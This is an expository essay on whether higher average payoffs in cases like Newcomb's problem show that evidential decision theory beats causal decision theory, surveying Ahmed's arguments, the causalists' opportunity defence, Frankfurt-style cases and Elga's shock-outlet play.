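# When Do Higher Payoffs Show That a Decision Theory Is Better?

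## What a difference in payoffs can be evidence of

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what she believes and wants. Rival theories agree about most everyday choices but disagree about a family of odd ones. Philosophers often compare the theories by describing a problem, working out how much money each theory's followers would make, and counting a larger sum in a theory's favour. This method is appealing because a decision theory is supposed to help people get what they want. But people also get what they want through luck or a head start, so a difference in payoffs is evidence of good choosing only to the extent that nothing else explains it.

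### Acts, circumstances and expected utility

An act is something the agent can choose to do. A state is a way the world might be that affects how the act turns out, and an act and a state together determine an outcome. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. Philosophers usually use dollars to represent utility, assuming that each additional dollar is worth as much to the agent as the last. Credence is the agent's degree of belief in something, from 0 to 1. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the subject's basic slogan as choosing the act with the highest expected utility.

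The slogan doesn't specify which probabilities to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* begins with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. His mistake is to treat the result as settled when studying would help him pass.

One repair, which the philosopher David Lewis adopted in 1981, is to divide the possibilities by what the act cannot affect. Lewis worked with "dependency hypotheses", complete specifications of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. A plainer word for these is "circumstances", meaning everything that affects the outcome and that her present act cannot causally change. The student's possible circumstances are, roughly, that he would pass either way, that he would pass only if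 he studied, and that he would fail either way. Suppose his credences in these are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, that passing adds 10 to his utility, and that the effort of studying lowers it by 1. Then studying has an expected utility of 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × (−1) = 7 and not studying has an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 = 3, so he should study.

Write K for a circumstance, P for the agent's credence, and u(A, K) for the utility of doing act A in circumstance K. The two standard theories then differ in one term:

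Evidential decision theory (EDT): V(A) = Σ P(K | A) · u(A, K)

Causal decision theory (CDT): U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(A, K)

Each sum runs over all the circumstances, and each theory recommends the act with the highest total. P(K | A) is the agent's credence in K on the supposition that she does A. An EDT agent therefore chooses the act that would be the best evidence of a good outcome, while a CDT agent chooses the act with the best expected causal effects. In *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a 2018 collection of essays, Gallow says that EDT recommends the act that gives the best news about the world and CDT the act that does most to improve it. Usually the two theories recommend the same act. If the student's decision to study would give him no new information about which circumstance he is in, P(K | A) equals P(K) for every K and the formulas give identical totals.

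### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the best-known case of disagreement in 1969, after he learnt it from the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Yesterday a predictor forecast her choice, and he put the million in the opaque box only if he forecast one-boxing. She knows all this, and nothing she does now can change what the opaque box holds.

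| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let the predictor be 99% reliable, meaning that he correctly forecasts 99 in every 100 one-boxers and 99 in every 100 two-boxers. The figure has to hold for each group separately. If 99 people in 100 one-box, a lazy predictor who always forecasts one-boxing is right 99% of the time overall, and every two-boxer leaves with $1,001,000. With 99% reliability in both groups, the averages are:

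One-boxers: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxers: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

If an agent's credences match the predictor's record, EDT's formula gives the same two numbers, so EDT recommends one-boxing. The predictor only needs to be more than 50.05% reliable for one-boxers to do better on average at these stakes.

CDT's formula uses the agent's unconditional credence p that the box is full. The expected utility of one-boxing is 1,000,000p, and that of two-boxing is 1,000,000p + 1,000. Two-boxing's expected utility is 1,000 higher whatever p is, so CDT recommends it.

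Both results describe the same people. Suppose there were 100 one-boxers and 100 two-boxers, and the predictor was right about 99 in each group. The opaque box was full for 99 one-boxers, who got $1,000,000 each, and for one two-boxer, who got $1,001,000. It was empty for the other one-boxer, who got nothing, and for the other 99 two-boxers, who got $1,000 each. Two-boxers got $1,000 more than one-boxers whose opaque box had the same contents, but their overall average was $979,000 lower.

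Nozick found that almost everyone he asked thought the answer was obvious, but they split almost evenly over what it was. Spencer, in *Newcomb's Problem*, another review of the 2018 collection, cites a later survey of professional philosophers in which roughly 55% took a stand. Of those, about 40% were one-boxers and 60% were two-boxers. Some of the disagreement is over what the problem is. Gallow notes that José Luis Bermúdez, a contributor to the collection, reserves the name "Newcomb's problem" for cases where EDT and CDT conflict, and doubts that realistic cases qualify. Bermúdez thinks a realistic agent could gather all the readily available evidence about the prediction before acting. Her act would then give her no further evidence, so EDT would also recommend two-boxing. The more common assumption is that her choice remains evidence of the prediction up to the end, so EDT and CDT conflict.

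### A third theory

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) sets out functional decision theory (FDT) as a rival to both causal and evidential decision theory. FDT differs from them over what the agent is choosing. An FDT agent thinks of her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function that takes in beliefs and goals and returns an act. She chooses as if she were settling that output wherever anyone runs the function or predicts it. The paper gives the example of two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both will show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. In Newcomb's problem, a good predictor's model of the agent is something like the second calculator. When she imagines one-boxing, she therefore imagines that he predicted it and filled the box, so she one-boxes.

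EDT gives the same answer, but it disagrees with FDT about correlations that involve no prediction. In the smoking lesion problem, a hypothetical lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the standard reading, an EDT agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. An FDT agent smokes, as a CDT agent does, because the lesion does not model her decision. FDT still lacks a satisfactory account of how an agent should reason about what would follow if a function gave an output that it logically cannot give. Yudkowsky and Soares call this gap the theory's main drawback relative to CDT.

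### Luck and confounds

Someone who buys a $2 lottery ticket and wins $1,000,000 ends up much richer than a neighbour who kept his $2. But if her chance of winning was one in ten million, the ticket was worth ten cents, and buying it was a poor way to make money. Her win is evidence that she was lucky. Averaging over enough tickets corrects for this luck and shows that buyers lose about $1.90 per ticket.

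In Newcomb's problem, one two-boxer in a hundred gets $1,001,000, which is more than any one-boxer can get. That player is like a lottery winner. *Riches and Rationality* (Gallow 2019) is a dialogue between Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer, in which Erica dismisses such a winner as lucky. She points out that as the number of rounds grows, the chance that a player's average return is close to his expected return approaches 100%. So the $979,000 gap between the average returns of one-boxers and two-boxers is not luck, and it would show up just as clearly among a million players as among two hundred.

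A large sample does not correct for a confound, which is a difference between the compared agents, other than the one being tested, that affects their payoffs. Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) describes a flu treatment that does worse than a placebo because someone has poisoned all the treated patients and nobody else. Adding more patients would not fix the result, because the trial measures the combined effect of the drug and the poison. Here the drug is the independent variable, recovery is the dependent variable, and a control is whatever keeps other influences on recovery out of the comparison. When Greene applies these terms to decision theory, payoffs are the dependent variable, and either single acts or whole decision theories are the independent variable.

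Whether the poison confounds the evidence depends on the question. It should matter a great deal to someone deciding which arm of that trial to join, but anyone who wants to know whether the drug treats flu should subtract the poison's effect. Everyday confounds are easy to spot. For example, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz observes that everyone who flies First Class is rich, and nobody takes this as a reason to buy a First Class ticket.

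Confounds are harder to see in comparisons of decision theories. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), Wells separates doing well because of one's decisions from doing well because of one's opportunities, and a difference in opportunities alone can produce a payoff gap. False beliefs can produce one too, and Greene thinks that holding the resulting losses against a theory is as absurd as demanding that a flu treatment cure people who wrongly believe they have flu. Sampling also matters. In a case from Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer writes only to people he predicts will pay, so an average over those who receive his letter leaves out almost everyone protected by a disposition to refuse. The choice of problem or opponent may also determine the result in advance, since, as Weatherson points out in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024), a philosopher can come up with cases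 for almost any pair of theories where one does better on average than the other.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The contents of the opaque box differ between one-boxers and two-boxers, and they account for nearly all the money. Are they a confound, like the poison, or part of what one gets by one-boxing? The arithmetic cannot answer that. Erica and Chloe in Gallow's dialogue agree on every number and still disagree about which numbers to compare. Each imagines facing the problem over and over. In the long run that a one-boxer should expect, the box is full 99% of the time; in the long run that a two-boxer should expect, it is full 1% of the time. With the usual sums, the average returns are these:

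| | Average from one-boxing | Average from two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Box full 99% of the time | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Box full 1% of the time | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Erica compares the top left figure with the bottom right one, because each act should be paired with the long run it makes probable. Chloe compares figures within a row, because players cannot change which row they are in.

The main views about payoffs differ over what a fair comparison must hold fixed. People who ask two-boxers "Why ain'cha rich?" side with Erica, who wants the players to have the same options, evidence and desires but lets the contents of the box vary with the choice. Wells sides with Chloe. On their view, the contents are part of the agent's circumstance and outside the agent's control, and a comparison that lets them vary credits one-boxers with money that someone else put there.

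Greene thinks the two sides may be testing different things. A test of acts starts when the agent can act, and the contents of the boxes stay fixed. A test of decision theories starts when she could adopt one, which may be before the prediction, so the theory she adopts can affect the contents. Yudkowsky and Soares instead restrict the problems, counting payoffs only where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends on nothing about her except her behaviour in that problem.

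Sceptics argue that no choice of what to hold fixed is neutral. If we fix the contents of the box, we assume that an agent should get credit only for what she causes, whereas if we let them vary, we assume that she should get credit for more than that. CDT and its rivals disagree about which assumption is right, so each side's comparison relies on the principle it is meant to support.

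## The view that the theory whose followers end up richer is better

Evidentialists, who defend EDT, argue that a theory that recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem is a bad guide to choice, because one-boxers can expect to get rich and two-boxers cannot. This argument is as old as modern decision theory, and Arif Ahmed has been its most persistent recent advocate.

### From average returns to bad advice

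Price and Ahmed (2012), in *Arntzenius on ‘Why ain’cha rich?’*, give the argument in four steps. As Weatherson reports them, they run roughly as follows:

1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxing brings in more on average than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. So CDT commits anyone facing Newcomb's problem to the foreseeably worse option.

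People who hold this view conclude that one-boxing is rational. They argue that if everybody knows that people who break CDT's rule will make more on average than people who keep it, it is rational to break the rule.

Step 1 is arithmetic. With a 99% reliable predictor, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. Step 2 can be established without a survey, because anyone who accepts the description of the problem can work out the averages. Causalists, the defenders of CDT, accept both steps. The problem is in step 3, where "does better" has two meanings. It can mean that people who one-box end up with more than people who two-box, or that a given person would end up with more by one-boxing than by two-boxing. Causalists accept the first claim but reject the second, because whatever the person's opaque box contains, she would have $1,000 more if she took both boxes.

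Ahmed grants that last point but calls it "beside the point", as quoted in *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz's blog post on Ahmed's 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. He thinks causalists have only an intuition that it matters what would happen if one acted otherwise, and that they keep it despite overwhelming evidence that people who consider this do worse.

Ahmed also restricts the principle of dominance, which forbids choosing an act when another act does better in every state. Everyone has to restrict it somehow, or the student who thought that studying for his exam was wasted effort would be right. Weirich (2015) explains in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, a review of Ahmed's book, that causalists apply the principle only where the acts do not affect the states. Ahmed applies it only where the acts are not evidence about the states. Both restrictions block the student's argument,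 but only Ahmed's also blocks the dominance argument for two-boxing.

### Why it matters that the result is foreseeable

A lottery winner's wealth doesn't show that she was wise to buy a ticket. Before the draw, people could foresee only that buyers would lose money on average, so a comparison of foreseeable returns counts against buying. In Newcomb's problem, the same kind of comparison gives little weight to the rare two-boxer who finds the opaque box full. Elga's *Newcomb University* quotes Ahmed, who is as sure that one-boxing will enrich us as he is that water will wet us and fire will burn.

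Two-boxers foresee all this too. Lewis, who defends two-boxing, admits in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that they "knew what to expect", so they cannot blame their smaller winnings on having been misled. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, thinks the argument gets its force from this foresight. Before they face a problem, ideal followers of a theory can expect that one act would generally leave them richer, yet they do the other when they face it.

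What an agent can foresee depends on her evidence, which may change before she chooses. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million only for people he expects to take one box whatever they see. People who would do this nearly always find the million. EDT's followers take both boxes, because once they see the contents, their choice gives them no further evidence about the money. They usually find $1,000 in one box and nothing in the other. EDT's followers now seem to do foreseeably worse than people who take one box.

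According to Schwarz, Ahmed answers that "foreseeable" means foreseeable on the evidence the agent has when she chooses. Someone looking at an empty box cannot foresee a million from any act. In Gallow's dialogue, Erica gives a similar answer about Fred, a contestant who saw the million and took only that. Erica saw an empty box, so she and Fred had different evidence, and in her view they were not making the same choice.

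Meacham considers what the agent can foresee earlier, before she looks. At that point, a follower of EDT expects committed one-boxers to end up richer than she will, and she takes both boxes anyway. A follower of CDT is in the same position in the original problem. Ahmed therefore has to consider what the agent can foresee after she has looked. An argument of Lewis's shows that EDT never recommends the foreseeably worse option at that later point.

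Lewis imagines a predictor who announces that he will leave the million for whoever makes the choice that EDT counts as irrational. The agent believes him. If EDT counts either choice as irrational, then making that choice is a nearly certain sign of the million, so EDT recommends it. If EDT permits both choices, nobody gets the million, so EDT recommends two-boxing for the sake of the $1,000 and counts one-boxing as irrational after all. Every possibility leads to a contradiction, so the predictor cannot carry out his plan and can reward what EDT counts as irrational only "by surprise".

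### Expected return as the standard of rational choice

If EDT can never recommend the foreseeably worse option, the argument may just be measuring CDT by EDT's standard. Wells makes this objection to one common version of the argument. Its first premise is that one-boxing is the only act that maximises expected return in Newcomb's problem. Its second is that an act is rational if and only if it maximises expected return. It follows that only one-boxing is rational. But "expected return" means V(A), the quantity that EDT's followers maximise, so the second premise is EDT itself, and a causalist has no reason to grant it.

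She could even use the same words to defend two-boxing. If she thinks the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty, and weights the payoffs by those unconditional credences, she values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000. Schwarz objects in the same way to Ahmed's use of "foreseeable". He argues that if we rank decision rules by the payoffs that conditional probabilities make foreseeable at the moment of choice, we are asking which rules agree with EDT.

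### Rational advice as the best explanation of wealth

Wells thinks evidentialists do better to present the argument as an inference to the best explanation, which starts from a fact and infers whatever would best account for it. People who regularly buy lottery tickets end up poorer, on average, than people who keep their money, and the best explanation is that tickets are a bad bet. Likewise, people who follow EDT in Newcomb's problem end up richer, on average, than people who follow CDT. According to this version of the argument, the best explanation is that EDT's advice is rational there and CDT's is irrational.

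This version does not define rational choice as maximising V(A), so a causalist can accept its form and dispute only its explanation of why one-boxers are richer. Wells disputes that explanation. He thinks one-boxers are rich because the predictor usually gives them a full box to choose from. An evidentialist could reply that the boxes are full because the predictor foresaw one-boxing, but causalists agree with that. To conclude that one-boxing is rational, the evidentialist must add that it is rational to choose the act that goes with a full box, which brings back the premise about expected return.

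*Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* (Ahmed 2019) describes the popular argument for one-boxing as the claim that one-boxing maximises expected return. Ahmed and Price reason from a known difference in average returns to what an agent should do, so Ahmed does not need to explain why anyone is rich. They could grant that one-boxers are rich only because their boxes were full, and still hold that an agent who knows the averages should one-box. Ahmed therefore needs the expected-return reading, and he has to deal with the charge of circularity.

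### Answers to the charge of circularity

If we average only over rounds in which the opaque box has the same contents, two-boxers get more. Schwarz quotes Ahmed's complaint that causalists have no "non-question-begging justification" for treating those rounds as the significant ones. Schwarz agrees, but part of his own reply is that Ahmed's grouping has no such justification either, which would leave the two sides deadlocked. Ahmed needs a reason that does not already assume EDT for judging acts by their expected return.

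EDT and CDT agree about whether to buy a lottery ticket, because buying one gives the buyer no evidence about which number will win. So although people judge investments and lottery tickets by their average results, cases like this cannot favour one theory over the other.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, reject EDT but fairly describe its appeal, which suggests a more promising defence. An agent who asks how much utility she would get from an act A needs to consider only the possibilities in which she does A, and among those the probability of a circumstance K is P(K | A). In Newcomb's problem, two-boxers rarely find the opaque box full, so on this way of thinking an agent should give that outcome correspondingly little weight.

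Isaacs and Levinstein argue that the following case exposes a flaw in the "Why ain'cha rich?" defence of EDT. Captors toss a fair coin to decide whether to free John or torture him. In each of two rounds, he sees a light that matches the coin with 90% probability, green for freedom and red for torture. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to guarantee that any later light will also be red. The captors then erase his memory of the round. John now sees red. He doesn't know which round it is, but he is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red.

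If John is someone who pays, a red light is weaker evidence of torture, since he may be in the second round, looking at a light he rigged himself. Paying is therefore good news, and EDT recommends it. But paying has no effect on the coin. Among many such captives, half of those disposed to pay and half of those disposed to refuse would be tortured, and the payers would be poorer. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that EDT recommends paying only on a contested view of how John should adjust his credences when he doesn't know which round he is in. If that view is right, an act can maximise V(A) even though people disposed to do it are worse off on average.

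Ahmed can also appeal to judgements about other cases, such as one Weirich describes called Betting on the Past. Alice is confident that her choice is free and that past events determine it. She must take one of two bets on P, the proposition that the past was such as to cause her to take the second.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Second bet | wins $1 | loses $10 |

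If Alice takes the second bet, P is true and she wins $1. If she takes the first, P is false and she loses $1. But P is about the past, and the first bet pays $9 more than the second whether P is true or false, so CDT recommends the first. Ahmed thinks it is intuitively clear that she should take the second. Causalists reply that if P is false, she would have lost $10 by taking the second bet.

Anyone who finds this reply unconvincing has some reason to judge acts by what they are evidence of, and can apply that standard to Newcomb's problem without arguing in a circle. But the case for one-boxing then rests mainly on the judgement about Alice, and the wealth of one-boxers adds little to it.

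### Riches as a prima facie reason

Meacham states a weaker principle. If we expect one theory's followers to be generally richer than another's, this seems to be a prima facie reason to favour the first theory, meaning a reason that counts unless something defeats it. A causalist can accept this principle without giving up her view, because it does not define rational choice as maximising expected return. She also has to admit that Newcomb's problem provides such a reason to favour EDT, since she too expects EDT's followers to leave with about a million dollars and CDT's followers with about a thousand.

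The standard causalist reply comes from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who wrote in 1978 that if a good predictor richly rewards irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Meacham thinks this is too weak to defeat the reason for favoring the theory whose followers end up richer. The reply shows that causalists can consistently ignore the money, but evidentialists will deny that one-boxing is irrational, and an undecided person is given no reason to ignore the money.

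A causalist could defeat this reason for preferring EDT by showing that the gap in wealth comes from unequal opportunities. She could also show that the same principle supports a theory nobody should accept. With transparent boxes, for instance, the principle favours people who would take one box even when they can see that it is empty. Or she could show that EDT's followers are not generally richer. Frank Arntzenius has devised a baseball-betting case in which CDT's followers do better. Meacham thinks the transparent boxes and the baseball bets defeat the reason, unless we excuse EDT's followers for losing money in those cases.

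A possible excuse for the EDT followers' losses is that they cannot bind themselves, that is, commit irrevocably to a later act. An EDT follower who could bind herself would commit to one-boxing before she saw the transparent boxes, and the predictor would fill hers. In the baseball case she would commit to the better bets. If we disregard losses suffered only by people who cannot bind themselves, neither case counts against EDT. The excuse does not work for CDT, because a CDT follower can lose even if she can bind herself. If the predictor made his forecast before she was born, nothing she does can influence it, so she takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Wealth would therefore favour EDT if we accepted the excuse. But Meacham argues that we should not accept it, and without it he finds that wealth does not favour EDT over CDT.

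## The view that richer agents were given better opportunities

Causalists accept that one-boxers end up richer but deny that they get rich by choosing well. Nearly all one-boxers face a full box, and nearly all two-boxers an empty one. So a two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 took the best option she had, while a one-boxer who leaves with $1,000,000 could have had $1,001,000. Ahmed calls this reply the opportunity defence.

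Schwarz imagines hosting a dinner for decision theorists. He offers a five-star menu to people with a record of endorsing CDT, and a choice between rotten rat meat and stale bread to people with a record of endorsing EDT. The causalists eat better, but nobody would count this in favour of CDT, because the host decided who got which menu. Causalists think the predictor in Newcomb's problem is like this host, except that the predictor favours evidentialists.

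### From Gibbard and Harper to Joyce

The defence goes back to Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, published in 1978 and again in 1981. They start from the idea that someone weighing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if she performed it.

In Newcomb's problem, what a two-boxer would have got by one-boxing depends on how we imagine the act. Suppose a woman is about to take both boxes, and the opaque one is empty. If we imagine her one-boxing and also revise the past so that the predictor foresaw it, she gets a million. Philosophers call this backtracking. Gibbard and Harper change only the act and keep the past as it was, so she gets nothing. Before choosing, she might think "If I were to one-box I would get a million" and "If I were to two-box I would get just a thousand". *Two-boxing is irrational*, a paper on the other side,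 points out that on Gibbard and Harper's reading, the thought about the act she does not perform is false.

In 1981 Lewis agreed with Gibbard and Harper that a predictor who rewards irrationality will make irrational people rich. He added that two-boxers never had any choice about whether to have a million, because when they chose "there were no millions to be had". He thought something similar holds for everyone who faces the problem. Both acts bring the million if the opaque box is full, and neither does if it is empty, so nobody in Newcomb's problem chooses between a million and a thousand. Anyone can check this against the description of the problem without first deciding which act is rational.

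Lewis did not think the defence would force one-boxers to change their minds, and he called the result a standoff. One-boxers reason with sentences like "if I take one box I will be a millionaire", while Lewis reasoned with sentences like "if I took only one box, I would be poorer by a thousand". Someone who is about to choose can accept both sentences, so the dispute is over which should guide her. Lewis also argued that EDT never recommends the foreseeably worse option, so one-boxers can consistently deny that a predictor can foreseeably enrich the irrational.

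James Joyce's 1999 book *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* gives the defence from the agent's point of view, in a passage that Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes in his blog post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. A psychologist has put $1,000,000 in the bank account of anyone he expected to refuse a further $1,000. Irene refuses the $1,000 and Rachel takes it. Asked why she isn't rich, Rachel answers that she is the type who takes the money, and that both she and the psychologist knew this. She therefore had good reason to believe, before she chose, that the million was not in her account and that $1,000 was the most she could get. This adds to Lewis's point about empty boxes, which would hold even if the agent had no idea that hers was empty.

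Irene then asks whether Rachel wishes she were the refusing type. Joyce thinks Rachel should say yes, because being that type would have made her rich. But he says Rachel is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice". Yudkowsky objects that the psychologist pays for a predicted choice, whatever reasoning leads to it, so Rachel can only be envying Irene's choice. His advice is "Just do the act you envy." Rachel can reply that refusing the $1,000 now would leave her with nothing, because the million is not in her account. She wishes she had been the refusing type when the psychologist assessed her, and it is too late for that.

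### Blue eyes and brain scans

Wells supports the defence with a case, Bluecomb, in which the richer agent clearly isn't richer because of better choices. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but the day before, a reliable observer looks at the agent and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if he judges that the agent has blue eyes. Two people play once a month. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes only the opaque box and usually makes $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both boxes and usually makes $1,000. Both think of each round as a one-off and forget it afterwards, so neither can learn from the results.

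After a year in which the observer makes no mistakes, Blue has $12,000,000 and Green has $12,000. Green made as much as it could each month. Blue could have made more every month, and over the year it left behind $12,000, as much as Green made in total.

Wells uses the case to parody the argument against CDT. Suppose that one-boxers in Bluecomb tend to have blue eyes, that an "insane theory" advises one-boxing there, and that a "sane theory" advises two-boxing. The insane theory's followers are richer on average. If the best explanation of a gap in wealth were always that the richer group had better advice, the insane theory's advice would be rational, which it obviously isn't. The theory's followers are richer because most of them have blue eyes, and the observer gives blue-eyed people more to choose from.

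Wells applies this to Newcomb's problem by supposing that the predictor scans the agent's brain and forecasts one-boxing if and only if he finds a certain neural property, E. His forecasts are usually right, since most one-boxers have E and most two-boxers do not. Eva, who follows EDT, grows rich, while Casey, who follows CDT, does not. Wells thinks E explains this difference just as eye colour explains the gap between Blue and Green. People usually find a full box if they have E and an empty one if they don't, and nobody can acquire or lose E by choosing.

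Chloe, the two-boxer in Gallow's dialogue, makes a similar point about inherited wealth. An heir may be richer than a better investor, so we judge his investments by what they added to his fortune. The predictor in the dialogue is 90% reliable, so on average a one-boxer has $901,000 available and leaves $1,000 of it behind, while a two-boxer has $101,000 available and takes it all. Erica, the one-boxer, agrees that leaving the $1,000 did not cause the million to be there, but she thinks she deserves credit for the million because leaving the $1,000 was evidence that it was there.

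Erica's answer would not help Blue, because Blue and Green know the colour of their own eyes. They already have good evidence about what is in the box, and their choices add nothing to that evidence. Wells acknowledges in a note that EDT therefore recommends two-boxing in Bluecomb, so EDT is not the insane theory. In the usual version of her case, Eva does not know whether she has E, and one-boxing is good evidence that she does.

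Evidentialists can use this difference to dismiss the comparison between Blue and Green without accepting the opportunity defence. They think a comparison is fair only if the agents have the same evidence, and Blue and Green have different evidence about the box. Wells could remove the difference by supposing that the players do not know their own eye colour and that one-boxing is evidence of blue eyes. But EDT would then recommend one-boxing, and people who one-box in Newcomb's problem would have little reason to find that absurd.

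Unlike E, eye colour also has no bearing on how a person decides. If someone had persuaded Blue years ago to take both boxes, Blue would still have blue eyes and would usually make $1,001,000 each round. If someone had persuaded Eva to become a two-boxer before the scan, she would probably have lacked E and made $1,000. So Eva's wealth, unlike Blue's, depends on her being a one-boxer. This matters if we are asking which theory it would pay to hold before the scan. After the scan, what Eva takes doesn't affect whether she has E, and Wells's explanation applies to her choice. He does think payoffs can count against a theory when opportunities are equal, and he designs another case, Newcomb Coin Toss, to show that they count against EDT.

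### Ahmed's reply from Frankfurt cases

Ahmed questions the claim that two-boxers had no opportunity to get the million. His main example comes from Harry Frankfurt, who used it in 1969 in a debate about moral responsibility. A man called Black wants Jones to do something and will make him do it if necessary. Jones does it for his own reasons, so Black never steps in. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is responsible even though he could not have done otherwise. Ahmed's main argument needs only the claim that Jones could not have done otherwise.

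Ahmed's version takes place during the 2008 US presidential election. Jones votes by pressing a button, O for Obama or M for McCain. He never decides to press M unless a pattern called N* has appeared in his brain a few seconds earlier, though N* can appear without his pressing M. Black has put a chip in Jones's brain that detects N*. In all four of Ahmed's cases, N* never appears, Black does nothing, and Jones presses O. The cases differ in what Black would have done if the chip had detected N*, and in F4 the buttons pay out money instead of recording votes.

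| Case | What Black would do on detecting N* | What Jones could have done, according to Ahmed |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Make Jones choose to vote for Obama | He could not have voted for McCain |
| F2 | Nothing, because the chip only monitors Jones | He could have voted for McCain |
| F3 | Reprogram the voting machine so that both buttons record a vote for Obama | He could have pressed M, but could not have voted for McCain |
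| F4 | Reprogram the machine so that both buttons pay an extra $1,000,000 | He could have pressed M, but could not have pressed M without getting $1,000,000 |

In F1, Jones can vote for McCain only if N* appears and he does not then choose Obama. Black has made sure these two things never happen together, and Ahmed thinks this kind of outside control removes an opportunity. In F2, Black merely watches, which takes no opportunity away from Jones. F3 combines the two cases, since Black leaves Jones free to press either button but controls what the buttons do.

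F4 has the same structure with different outcomes. Pressing M normally pays nothing and pressing O pays $1,000. Black wants everyone who presses M to get $1,000,000, so if he detects N* he adds that sum to what each button pays. Jones knows this, presses O and gets $1,000.

F4 is a version of Newcomb's problem in which pressing M corresponds to one-boxing. Nothing Jones does now can change what the chip detected several seconds ago, and pressing O pays $1,000 more whether or not Black has detected N*, so CDT recommends O. For EDT, M is worth $1,000,000, because N* always comes before M. Let c be Jones's credence that Black has detected N*, given that Jones presses O. Then O is worth $1,000 + c × $1,000,000, so EDT recommends M whenever c is below 0.999.

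Ahmed rejects the opportunity defence. He argues that Jones had an opportunity to press M, but no opportunity to press M without getting $1,000,000. Jones therefore had an opportunity to get $1,000,000, and he cannot excuse getting only $1,000 by saying that he never had the chance to make more.

Jones might object that he could not have pressed M, since N* had not appeared in his brain. Ahmed replies that a person's own brain state may not deprive him of an opportunity as another person's interference does. Even if it does, Jones could have waited and pressed M later. Ahmed also suggests a version in which N* nearly always comes before M but does not have to. Jones could then press M and get nothing, though this would be very unlikely. Ahmed compares him to a man whom Black has shut in a room behind a combination lock with 100 million settings. The man might guess the combination, but we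 would not ordinarily say that he has an opportunity to leave.

### How a causalist can refuse the conclusion

Ahmed concludes that if Black's readiness to intervene deprives Jones of an opportunity to vote for McCain in F1, then the opportunity defence fails in F4. A causalist can accept this conditional but deny that Black deprives Jones of anything in F1.

On the notion of opportunity that Ahmed says the causalist would need, a person has an opportunity to bring something about if it would have happened had he chosen a certain one of his options. To work out what would have happened, we hold fixed everything that his choice does not causally affect. In F4 Black had not detected N*, so if Jones had pressed M, he would have got nothing. He therefore had an opportunity to press M without getting the million, and no opportunity to get the million. But Black had not detected N* in F1 either,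 so by the same reasoning, if Jones had chosen McCain, Black would not have stopped him. The causalist must therefore say that Jones had an opportunity to vote for McCain in F1 after all.

This position is consistent, and it uses the same way of imagining alternatives that Gibbard and Harper applied to Newcomb's problem. It will be hard to accept for anyone who finds it obvious that Black has left Jones no alternative.

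Ahmed also doubts that lacking an opportunity in the causalist's sense is always an excuse. In Frankfurt's original story, Black waits until Jones has made up his mind and would force him to vote for Obama only if he had decided on McCain. Jones therefore has no opportunity to vote for McCain, even in the causalist's sense, yet he still seems responsible for wholeheartedly voting for Obama. Ahmed suspects that two-boxers are likewise responsible for being comparatively poor, though he only sketches the argument.

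Ahmed adds a case from William MacAskill in which the opaque box may contain a wish that would save a million terminally ill children, and the transparent box contains a stick of gum. Ahmed thinks it is reasonable to blame someone who takes both boxes for gambling other people's lives on outwitting the predictor. A causalist would answer that leaving the gum behind would not have saved anyone.

That answer does not depend on what we call an opportunity. Even if we accept Ahmed's use of the word and agree that Jones had an opportunity to get a million in F4, Jones would still have been $1,000 poorer if he had pressed M. Ahmed's argument therefore casts doubt on the excuse that two-boxers never had a chance at the million, but it does not weaken the dominance argument for two-boxing.

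### Would the defence excuse a theory that keeps hurting its followers?

A two-boxer can repeat the opportunity defence no matter how often she loses. Elga's short play *Newcomb University* illustrates this with electric shocks instead of prizes. Professor Causey, a causalist, shows a potential donor, Ms. Neutra, around his building. He puts his finger in every special electrical outlet they pass and gets a painful shock each time, but he explains that he is doing it to reduce the shocks he receives.

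The outlets scan the brain of anyone who approaches and choose a program according to whether they predict a touch:

| | Outlet predicted a touch | Outlet predicted no touch |
|---|---|---|
| Touching | Regular shock | Pleasant melody |
| Not touching | Worse shock | Nothing |

Touching the outlet is better in both columns, and the outlet selects its program before the person acts. But the scanners are so accurate that, as far as Causey knows, nobody has ever heard the melody or felt the worse shock. Freshmen who have not taken his course walk past unharmed, cats that get a shock learn to stay away, and only experts in avoiding shocks, such as Causey, keep getting them.

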